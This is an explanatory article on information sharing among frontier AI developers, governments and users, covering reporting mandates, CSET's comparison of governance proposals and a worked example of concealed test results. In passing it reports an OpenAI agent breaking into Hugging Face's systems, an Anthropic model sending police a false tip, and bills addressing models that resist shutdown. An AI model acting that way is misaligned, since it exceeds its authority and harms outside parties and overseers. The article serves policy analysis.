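# Information sharing between government, developers and users as a common requirement of frontier AI governance proposals

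## What is information sharing in AI governance, and who would tell whom what?

Information sharing in AI governance means passing safety-relevant facts about AI systems among the companies that build them, the governments that oversee them and the people who use them or are affected by them. These facts include test results, accident reports, methods attackers use to get around a model's safeguards, and warnings about spies. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning systems at or slightly beyond the current limit of capability.

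"Information sharing" can mean any flow of information about frontier AI between government, developers and users, including reports required by law and documents that companies publish. The term also has a narrower sense that covers only continuing and usually voluntary exchanges, which excludes a legally required accident report to a regulator. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, uses the narrower sense.

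In either sense, people who propose information sharing usually want a channel, meaning a standing arrangement by which defined information passes from those who hold it to those who can act on it. An engineer who phones a friend in government shares information, but this is not a channel unless both sides know in advance what to send and who will read it.

### The parties and what each of them knows

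Developers, the companies and other bodies that train frontier models, know the most about them. Their staff measure what a new model can do and test it for dangerous abilities, often well before the public hears of it. They also see attempts at misuse in the company's records and know about internal failures that nobody outside has noticed. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, called the result a "foresight gap", meaning that the British government could not see advances in AI coming and so could not prepare for them. They thought the gap was widening. Developers used to publish the design of a large model and the computing power used to train it, but when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 it withheld both, citing competition and safety.

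Mulani and Whittlestone argued that the British government would miss a good deal if it only tested developers' models itself, because it lacks the skills for some tests, some facts do not show in a model's behaviour, and a finished model arrives too late for long-range planning. They proposed that developers also voluntarily file a "training run report", with fuller versions before training, during training, before release and after release. The report would list every evaluation and its result, the amount of computing power, the number and type of chips, and the location of the hardware. Ideally the government would receive it at least a month before training began and again a month before release. The team receiving the reports could be small, with one policy manager and two subject experts.

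Governments hold intelligence about threats, much of it classified. A developer can watch its own network, but it has little way of knowing which foreign intelligence service plans to break in. According to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published by the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), senior American officials had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, and the White House adviser Anne Neuberger said that the government had already given leading laboratories cybersecurity briefings. Governments may also learn things about the models that others don't know. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

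Users are the people and organisations that put an AI system to work, including firms that build products on someone else's model, which are called deployers where the difference matters. Affected outsiders are people whom a system harms or touches although they neither built it nor chose to use it. Both groups see failures in everyday life that laboratory tests may not reproduce. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes a widely used health care algorithm, affecting millions of patients, in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered racial bias. It adds that consumers with no access to the institutions behind a system have turned to social media and the press, and that investigative journalists and civil society groups have done much of the work of exposing such faults.

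Users cannot easily tell whether a failure is a one-off or a known weakness, or whether the developer intended the system for their task. In a set of pledges that the Biden White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), leading companies acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use.

Independent evaluators, who test or audit models they did not build, stand between these groups. Brundage and colleagues recommended developing such auditing as an alternative to companies' assessments of themselves. An evaluator who works with several developers can compare them, which no single developer can do. But evaluators see only what a developer lets them see, and they may not be free to tell anyone else, including users. A government body can also act as an evaluator. NIST, the American federal standards institute,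 made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier company.

The table sets out the main flows, each with an example of what might pass along it.

| From | To | Example of content |
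|---|---|---|
| Developer | Government | Results of tests for dangerous abilities such as cyber-offence, together with the computing power used in training (Mulani and Whittlestone's proposed report) |
| Government | Developer | A briefing on the risk that foreign adversaries will try to steal a model (GovAI) |
| Developer | Developer | A newly found jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a model past its safeguards (Frontier Model Forum) |
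| User or outsider | Developer or government | A description of unsafe behaviour, sent in by a member of the public in return for a bounty (Brundage and colleagues) |
| Developer | User or public | A published account of a model's abilities, limits and unsuitable uses (White House) |

The same information may need to reach several of these parties. If a customer finds a jailbreak, the developer needs to hear about it first to fix the model. Other developers need to know because their models may have the same weakness. A government will want to know if the jailbreak could get the model to help with weapons, and deployers need a warning if their products depend on the safeguard that failed. Any public version has to leave out the details that would help other developers, because they would also help attackers.

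Some institutions combine flows of information. The presidential order of June 2026 directed the Treasury and several security agencies to form a clearinghouse that would gather information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The Congressional Research Service expects that such a body could strengthen the defences of firms that run critical infrastructure if it sends out timely intelligence they can act on. The Service also warns that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

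### Sharing, reporting and response

In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished information sharing, incident reporting and incident response by their timing, the direction in which information moves, their purpose and the actors involved. People often use the three terms interchangeably. The Forum objected to this because, it argued, a mechanism designed for one purpose tends to serve another badly.

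Suppose a developer's testers find that a series of harmless-looking questions leads a model to help plan an attack on a water supply, but nobody has yet used the method to cause harm. If the developer describes the method to its competitors, to researchers and to officials, that is information sharing in the narrow sense. This sharing is continuous, whether or not an accident has happened, and participants both give and receive information. Its purpose is to learn together and prevent harm. The Forum stresses that such exchange depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of an advantage.

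Now suppose that someone uses the method and damages a pumping station. Under incident reporting, if the event meets a set definition, the developer sends a formal notice to a designated authority within a fixed period. The information moves in one direction after the event, typically from industry to a regulator or oversight body, which uses it to learn what is going wrong and to supervise. A law, regulation or agreement usually requires the report, although a company can also report voluntarily.

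Incident response means stopping the damage. Engineers block the method while lawyers and security staff trace the accounts involved and help the affected parties recover. This happens in real time, and who shares information with whom depends on the circumstances. The developer's own teams generally lead, joined by outside specialists or government agencies in serious cases. A regulator that receives reports but has no staff to read them can't respond to incidents, which is why the Forum advises institutions to build reporting and response together.

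The distinction between voluntary sharing and compulsory reporting matters most for near misses, which are events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Forum would generally leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary sharing and keep compulsory reports for events that cross a defined threshold. It argues that a broad definition of reportable events would send the authority too many trivial reports, and that companies would tell one another less if joining an information-sharing group could trigger a legal duty to report.

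Both reasons are plausible, but the Forum has a stake in the outcome. Its members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, are among the companies that a wide reporting duty would cover. They already exchange information under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. Under the division of labour they prefer, a developer would largely decide for itself whether to tell a regulator about a close call. The Forum's terms describe real differences, but one can use them without accepting where it draws the line between voluntary and compulsory sharing.

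The scheme also has no separate place for ordinary users and no category for what developers publish to the general public. The Forum's comparison names industry, researchers and government as the actors in information sharing, and regulators and oversight bodies as the actors in reporting. Its definition of sharing also mentions civil society. A patient who complains about a faulty system is reacting to an event, as in incident reporting, but does so voluntarily and may have no designated authority to write to. User complaints and public disclosures count as information sharing only in the broad sense.

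### History before 2025

In April 2020, a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes called on developers to share more information about AI incidents. Brundage and colleagues defined an incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system "that causes or could cause harm", which includes many of the near misses that the Forum now treats separately. They said developers would not share this information unprompted, because a company that publishes its failures bears all the embarrassment while others benefit from the lessons. Companies therefore report mainly good news, which gives the public, regulators and users a skewed picture of the risks. To make companies more willing to report failures, the group proposed that a neutral third party collect accounts under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names. Another body might run a secure database,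 and dedicated researchers would look for patterns in it. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit body, already had a pilot, but its volunteers and contractors could use only publicly known cases.

Three years later, on 21 July 2023, the American government obtained promises from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to share information on managing AI risks with one another and with governments, civil society and academia, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text of the July pledges covered several of the flows in the table. Companies would establish or join a forum for sharing information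 about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards, offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who found weaknesses, and publish reports on significant new models. But where the pledges mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The text the White House released set no penalty for breaking the pledges and did not commit the government to tell the companies anything in return.

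A legal duty followed within months, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order required the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report to the federal government, on a continuing basis, on their training activities and plans, on who held the model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and how the weights were protected, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. These included any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found flaws in software or could copy itself.

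Until officials settled on a better definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the existence, location and total computing power of those clusters. The order set the threshold for a cluster at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A machine running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

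The order took its authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950, and critics disputed this legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible crises of supply and production, and that it gave President Biden no power to issue parts of the order. The Commerce Department nevertheless proposed a rule on 11 September 2024 that would have required quarterly filings under the reporting duty, according to *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024).

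President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, along with 77 other measures. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gives no reason specific to AI. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. CIO Dive describes his June 2026 order as an about-face and attributes it to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model. That order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain new models before other trusted partners receive them. Reporting is now compulsory only under state and European law. The federal review is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

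## Do frontier AI governance proposals all depend on shared information?

Many proposals for governing frontier AI go further than the voluntary federal review of June 2026. They differ on whether developers should need licences, who should pay for harm, and whether companies or governments should be in charge. In November 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, published *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The paper identifies the conditions that must hold for each of five American proposals to succeed. It found that information sharing among developers, users and government was one of the few conditions common to all five.

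### The CSET study

The researchers broke each proposal down with four questions: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. They then compared the answers to find the conditions each proposal depends on, which they called assumptions. For example, a proposal that gives work to auditors needs auditors who can do it, and one that relies on incident reports needs companies to have a consistent way to write them. A condition that several otherwise different proposals need is a shared prerequisite. CSET was interested in these because a policymaker who cannot yet choose among the proposals can still work on what most of them need.

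For industry, the researchers chose OpenAI's (2023) account of its safety practices, written for the AI Safety Summit in Britain. For civil society, they chose the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), which Accountable Tech wrote with the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The academic proposal was *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), which covers safety standards, oversight and licensing. The state proposal was California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The federal proposal was a framework on extreme risks from four senators, which the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published in April 2024.

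All five proposals need frameworks or standards for managing risk, information sharing among government, developers and users, and disclosures by companies about how they develop AI. Four need ways to make companies comply and to monitor AI's effects. Three need a system for reporting incidents. The proposals have less in common on technical measures, with only two or three relying on watermarks, on tracing a harm to the model that caused it, or on monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power.

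### Who would tell whom what

In four of the five proposals, the main recipient of information is a government body. Under the Senate framework, a developer would notify a federal oversight body before it began training a frontier model. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would separately report big purchases and heavy use. The oversight body would therefore have two sources of information about a large training run and could notice if one failed to report. Before a model's release, the body would evaluate its safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats and grant a tiered licence. A low-risk model might be released as open source, and a riskier one only to vetted customers. Officials would need test results detailed enough to tell these cases apart. The senators later turned the framework into a bill that would have created a review office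 in the Department of Commerce, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model, publish a redacted copy, and give California's attorney general the full version on request. Within 30 days of the model's first use, and every year after that, a senior officer would have had to sign an assessment of what harm the model could do and how the protocol might fail to prevent it. Operators of computing clusters would have had to find out whether their largest customers meant to train a frontier model, and to give the attorney general records on request.

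The bill also required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. An incident counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. Incidents could include theft of the model's weights, failure of the controls around the model, or the model acting in ways that no user had requested. Developers had to report these incidents even if nobody was hurt, so the duty covered many near misses.

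Anderljung and colleagues wrote before any of these deadlines existed and described the need in general terms. They argued that a regulator must understand the technology and the companies behind it to avoid regulating the wrong things. They listed four ways to gain this "regulatory visibility": companies can volunteer information, the law can compel reports, regulators or outside auditors can inspect, and the law can protect employees who disclose safety problems. They also wanted the government to collect only what it clearly needed and to show it to few people, because a leak would help an adversary.

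Accountable Tech and its partners would place the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to show at every stage that its system was not harmful by documenting the harms it could foresee and how it planned to prevent them. Once regulators approved the system, a public version of the documents would go into a federal database. The developer would also have to give users an easy way to complain, report serious risks swiftly, and tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and what it was for. Of the five proposals, Accountable Tech's includes the fullest exchange of information with users.

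OpenAI's text describes a different set of recipients. The company had started a working group within the Frontier Model Forum so that AI laboratories could warn one another confidentially about dangerous capabilities. It published system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and safety tests, for anyone to read. It also offered outsiders $200 to $20,000 for reporting security flaws. None of these arrangements names a government as a recipient. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged this gap and counted the system cards and the warnings between laboratories as disclosure.

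### How much the five really agree

All five proposals need information to move from those who have it to someone who can use it, but they do not all need the same channel. A government that built one of these channels would not satisfy the other proposals. A confidential channel between laboratories, like the one OpenAI described, would give the Senate framework's oversight body no information on which to base a licence. The Senate framework has no flow to or from ordinary users, although users are one of the three groups in CSET's category.

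The study's count of proposals that depend on information sharing also includes some that differ on whether developers should share information voluntarily. Accountable Tech and its partners rejected any scheme that relies on voluntary compliance, and they distrusted audits by a company's own staff or contractors. OpenAI's text describes voluntary practices almost throughout.

Two of the three unanimous findings, on information sharing and on disclosure, also overlap. A company that discloses how it develops AI is sharing information, so a proposal that includes disclosure will nearly always include information sharing. The two findings are better read as one result.

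Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge limits in CSET's method. They called a condition "shared" if at least two of the five proposals needed it, and advised anyone with a larger sample to set a higher bar. A blank cell in their tables means that a proposal does not explicitly address a condition, not that it rejects it. When three proposals need incident reporting, the other two may just not mention it. OpenAI's text, for instance, includes a bug bounty but no incident reports. These limits do not weaken a finding that holds for all five proposals, but they make the lower counts hard to interpret.

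A bigger problem is that the sample of five American proposals from 2023 and 2024 cannot represent the whole debate, and CSET did not claim that it could. The researchers also looked for proposals with concrete policy actions, which excludes people who would rather rely on the courts or do nothing. The five proposals did not arise independently either, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. *Frontier AI Regulation* had several co-authors who worked at OpenAI. The Senate framework and SB 1047 both used the threshold of 10^26 training operations from President Biden's executive order. OpenAI's text reports on the pledges that companies made to the White House in July 2023, which already included information sharing.

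### Proposals made in 2026

Proposals written after CSET chose its sample offer a partial check. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill would require companies that train frontier models to disclose information about them to the public, plan how to manage severe risks and report safety incidents. Independent verification organisations, licensed by a new official in the Department of Commerce, would review the companies' work. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

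Each of these powers depends on a separate flow of information. The verifiers need access to the developer's models and records, and the secretary needs to learn of a danger while there is still time to stop it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of verification, says the government could also revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable in practice. To do so, officials would need to hear about failures in models that the verifier had passed. Fathom also wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent, which would require earlier information.

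The bill has not become law. In September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it unclear what the new majority would do on AI. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

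Only three of CSET's five proposals needed incident reporting, but it appears in at least two other federal bills. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would combine tests before release with a voluntary reporting system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover the same kinds of event but make reporting compulsory. Developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about incidents such as stolen weights or a model that tried to resist shutdown, and the department would have 48 hours to notify leaders of Congress about the most serious ones (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

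The AI Kill Switch Act seems to depend less on shared information. Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, and it would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down. A developer could build the switch without telling anyone how the model works, but somebody must still know when to use it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lau and colleagues recount that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agent was responsible, and that OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. During those five days Hugging Face could not have told OpenAI to switch anything off. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, addresses this gap more directly. It would have NIST write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them,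 according to WLRN.

Company leaders have made proposals too. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged developers to increase AI capabilities more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the founder of xAI agreed with him, and President Trump dismissed the idea two days later. A company that slows down while its rivals speed up falls behind, so each will want evidence that the others are slowing down too. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei's first step was to embed outside evaluators in the companies, and that Anthropic committed to this on its own.

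These proposals fit CSET's finding, though their writers knew the same debates and in some cases the same people. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. That is one politician's impression, but it comes from outside CSET's sample and is consistent with its finding.

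### Why the tools of governance need information

Information sharing is needed because most governance tools require someone to make a decision about a model that someone else built. The information the decision-maker needs and the party that holds it both vary by tool.

Before a model is released, a licensing official must judge what it can do and whether its safeguards work, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Accountable Tech compares this with American drug regulation, in which a company submits its laboratory research before testing a drug on people, and the Food and Drug Administration later reviews the evidence from three phases of trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter those trials is approved. Without comparable evidence, a licensing office could not tell good applications from bad ones, so it would refuse or approve nearly all of them.

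Governments may also need the information well before a model is released. Anderljung and colleagues point out that someone may steal a model during development, and that companies often use models internally before selling them. They therefore considered a second licence for developing the most dangerous models. An official granting that licence would need to know about the developer's security and training plans, because there would be no finished model to test yet.

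Auditors need to see the developer's records as well as its model. SB 1047 would have given them unredacted documents, and Accountable Tech would give them full access to the company's data and API. If the developer chooses what the auditor sees, a clean report means little. The findings must also reach someone with the power to act on them, who under SB 1047 would have been the attorney general. But access does not guarantee a good audit. Narayanan and colleagues cite research on auditors who lacked independence and on audit standards with a poorly defined scope.

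People who write safety standards need to learn which precautions work from both developers, who know what they have tried, and users, who see what fails in ordinary work. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers pilot precautions with academics and civil society, and that the successful ones become standards. If developers report only their successes, a committee may recommend a precaution that another company has already found useless. Anderljung and colleagues also feared that regulating too early would entrench poor rules, so developers and users have to keep sharing information after a standard takes effect.

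Liability law leaves the decision to a court after the harm has happened. The court has to know which model caused the harm and, under an ordinary negligence rule, whether the developer took reasonable care. SB 1047 would have required developers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that others could trace a model's actions back to it. It would also have required them to keep test results while the model was on the market and for five years afterward, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. In judging reasonable care, the court could have compared a developer's safety protocol with those of its competitors, which would be difficult if companies kept their protocols secret. Without such records, the injured person has to prove what happened inside a company that has an incentive not to help.

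Emergency powers require the fastest information sharing. Whoever orders a shutdown must know that something has gone wrong, which model is involved and who can stop it. The developer or the operator of the computing cluster usually knows how to stop the model, but victims may notice the damage first. Hospitals and power companies that use the model know what would fail if it suddenly went offline. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which would be hard to judge without information from their customers. A report due within seven days, or even 72 hours, could arrive too late to inform a shutdown order, though it might still help prevent a second accident.

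### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a report can be worth and how it loses its value. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow a new model's release, and 10% of such models are dangerous. Allowing a safe model brings society a gain of 10, allowing a dangerous one brings a loss of 200, and holding a model back gives 0. A regulator who knows nothing else about the model can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 from allowing it, and therefore holds back every model, which leaves society with 0.

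Now suppose the developer tests each model and reports the result. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous, so the test clears 810 safe models and 20 dangerous ones. If the regulator allows the cleared models and holds the rest, society gains 8,100 and loses 4,000, an average net gain of 4.1 per model. Since the alternative was 0, the report is worth 4.1 per model.

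The developer may prefer to hide bad results. If it reports half of all flagged models as cleared, the regulator receives clean results for 45 more safe models and 40 more dangerous ones.

| Out of 1,000 models | Honest reports | Half of adverse results hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe models reported as cleared | 810 | 855 |
| Dangerous models reported as cleared | 20 | 60 |
| Gain from allowing the safe ones | 8,100 | 8,550 |
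| Loss from allowing the dangerous ones | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Average result per model | +4.1 | −3.45 |

Allowing models with a clean result now loses 3.45 on average. If the regulator knows that developers hide this much, it will hold every model again, and the report will have no value. This also keeps the 855 safe models with a clean report off the market, so honest developers lose out because others conceal results. If the regulator doesn't know, it will keep allowing models with a clean result and do worse than if it had never received a report.

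With these numbers, the developer only has to hide about 27% of its bad results for the report to lose all its value. If a dangerous model caused a loss of only 50, the regulator would allow every model even without information and gain 4 on average. An honest test would still raise this to 7.1.

In either case the report is useful only if it can change the decision. A regulator with no legal power to hold a model gains nothing from learning that it is dangerous, unless someone else can act on the warning. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the cost of testing and assumes the regulator knows how accurate the test is.

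### Can governments find out for themselves?

A government could test models itself and rely less on developers' word. In the example, a government test as accurate as the developer's would be worth the same 4.1 even if the developer reported nothing. But accuracy is hard to achieve from outside, for the reasons Mulani and Whittlestone gave. If the government's test caught only half of the dangerous models, while still flagging 10% of the safe ones, allowing cleared models would lose 1.9 on average and the regulator would go back to holding them all. With these stakes, the test has to catch about 60% of dangerous models to be worth anything. Government tests can replace a developer's results, but testing before release still requires the developer to hand over the model.

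Outsiders sometimes discover problems without a developer's help. Journalists and researchers find faults in products already on sale, and victims notice attacks, as Hugging Face did. These discoveries usually come after release or after damage, so they can support a lawsuit or a new standard but are of little use to an official deciding whether a model should be released.

Employees can warn the authorities early, and SB 1047 would have barred developers from preventing or punishing such disclosures when staff had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Records from companies that rent out computing power can also reveal a large training run that a developer has not mentioned. These records show how much hardware the developer used, but very little about what the model learned.

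Such sources work best as a check on developers' reports. Suppose, in the example, that auditors and employees reveal half of the hidden results, so that the developer conceals only a quarter of its bad results. Allowing cleared models would then yield about 0.3 on average, which is far below the 4.1 from honest reports but enough for the regulator to start using the reports again.

### Proposals that seem to need less

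Strict liability would make a developer pay for any harm its model caused, however careful the developer had been. A court would not need to know what precautions the developer took, and the developer, which has the information about the model, would still decide whether to release it. In the example, a developer that earned the gain of 10 and had to pay the full 200 would release only the models its test had cleared, and no regulator would need to see the results.

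The argument works only if the developer can pay and the victim can identify the developer. Suppose the developer's assets cover just 10 of the 200. Averaged over all models, releasing the flagged ones would then bring it a gain of 0.9 and a loss of 0.8, so it would profit from releasing models it believed to be dangerous. Compulsory insurance could close this gap, but an insurer would want to see the test results before setting a price. The victim would also still have to show which model caused the damage. Strict liability reduces how much information must be shared before release, and it is the strongest exception to CSET's finding as long as a company could pay for the possible harm.

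A ban can also do without some reports. As the example showed, a regulator that holds back every model has no use for test results, but it gives up the gains from safe models. How much information a ban requires depends on what it prohibits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a permanent ban on "superintelligence AI", which they defined partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN. To enforce that definition, someone would have to measure a system's abilities, ideally before it was finished, and the developer would be best placed to do so. The campaign group ControlAI would prohibit dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised replication, but its plan also includes licences, monitoring and continuing assessment of threats. A temporary pause also requires the information needed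 to judge when it is safe to resume.

Limits on computing power would be easier to check. A government could forbid training runs above a certain size and enforce the limit through the companies that make, sell or rent out AI chips. Developers would not have to reveal how their models behave, but chip suppliers would have to know who their customers were and what happened to the chips. Current export controls show that this can be difficult. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

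The limit would also need revision. OpenAI observed in 2023 that capabilities can rise dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. A training run below the limit might then produce a model as dangerous as those the limit was meant to prevent. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its thresholds every year, taking into account how much computing power had gone into models that proved likely to cause critical harm. The agency would have needed test results from developers to do this.

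## Why do developers hold back what they know, and which protections change that?

A regulator that sets thresholds from developers' test results depends on companies that have good reasons to withhold those results. Only some of these reasons are selfish, and a protection that addresses one may do nothing about another.

### The reasons for silence

Developers' most concrete fear is legal liability. A candid incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use this record against the company. Under a negligence rule, an ignored warning is evidence that the company did not take reasonable care.

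Developers also fear losing their lead. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that competitors could exploit descriptions of new capabilities or logs of real incidents. Giving the information only to officials doesn't remove the risk, because officials may pass it on. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) warns that if the British and American AI safety institutes share information too widely with their foreign counterparts, companies may withhold whatever the law doesn't compel them to hand over. An institute would then struggle to get that information if it didn't know what to ask for.

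Developers who talk directly to rivals also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing on matters such as prices or output. A conversation about a dangerous capability can easily turn to when each company plans to release its next model.

Even a developer that cared only about public safety would worry about leaks. Testers often need special methods to draw a dangerous ability out of a model, and Thurnherr observes that a description of these methods could help someone misuse the model. An adversary may also learn from test results alone which lines of research are worth pursuing.

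The risk to a company's reputation is greatest when only some companies report, because they alone bear the embarrassment. Kolt and colleagues therefore expect developers to hesitate until they have some assurance that their competitors will report too.

Finally, a company may want to finish investigating an accident before it tells anyone, because early accounts are often wrong. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better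 monitoring would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

Companies also disclose few specifics when the law requires them to warn investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the filings in which listed companies describe their risks. In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and it later did so in only 9% of them. In another 845 cases, the company had already disclosed the risk. After the incident, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases and made only non-specific revisions in 44%. These figures suggest that an incident seldom prompts a company to tell investors anything precise, but they do not prove concealment, because securities filings describe types of risk and need not list incidents.

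### Should silence count as bad news?

In theory, staying silent should hurt developers even without a reporting law. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, that the seller knows the number, and that the seller cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have promised "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, the buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and discloses the exact number.

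Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal data about a product but not misreport them. His proof relies on a rational buyer's estimates being right on average. If a vague report led buyers to overestimate bad products, it would also lead them to underestimate good ones. A salesman with a good product would then do better to reveal everything, so only worse products would still be reported vaguely. This repeats until no salesman can gain by hiding anything.

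If a developer published no results from its tests for biological weapons risk, people would, by this reasoning, suspect that it had the worst possible results. Every developer with better results would publish them to avoid that suspicion, so no law would be needed.

This reasoning depends on conditions that frontier AI does not meet. Grossman assumed that anyone could check the seller's statement afterwards without effort or expense, and that making the statement had almost no drawbacks for the seller. Buyers can count apples, but checking a claim about a model takes access, skill and computing power. Disclosure also has drawbacks for the reasons above. A developer with good results might keep them secret to avoid helping an attacker, so outsiders can't assume the worst when they hear nothing.

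The argument also requires buyers to know that the seller has the information, but a silent developer may not have looked for it. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act outside their limits, reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two known cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. Milgrom acknowledged this condition. The buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case of a salesman with an unknown amount of data to others. He also found that when a buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, the salesman presents the most favourable ones.

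Later experiments suggest that people are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a game in which a sender could disclose or withhold information from a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders left out, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Customers of AI companies rarely get such feedback, because serious failures are rare and may never become public. A regulator sees many filings and could become more sceptical with practice. It could also adopt a rule of treating every missing test result as a failed test.

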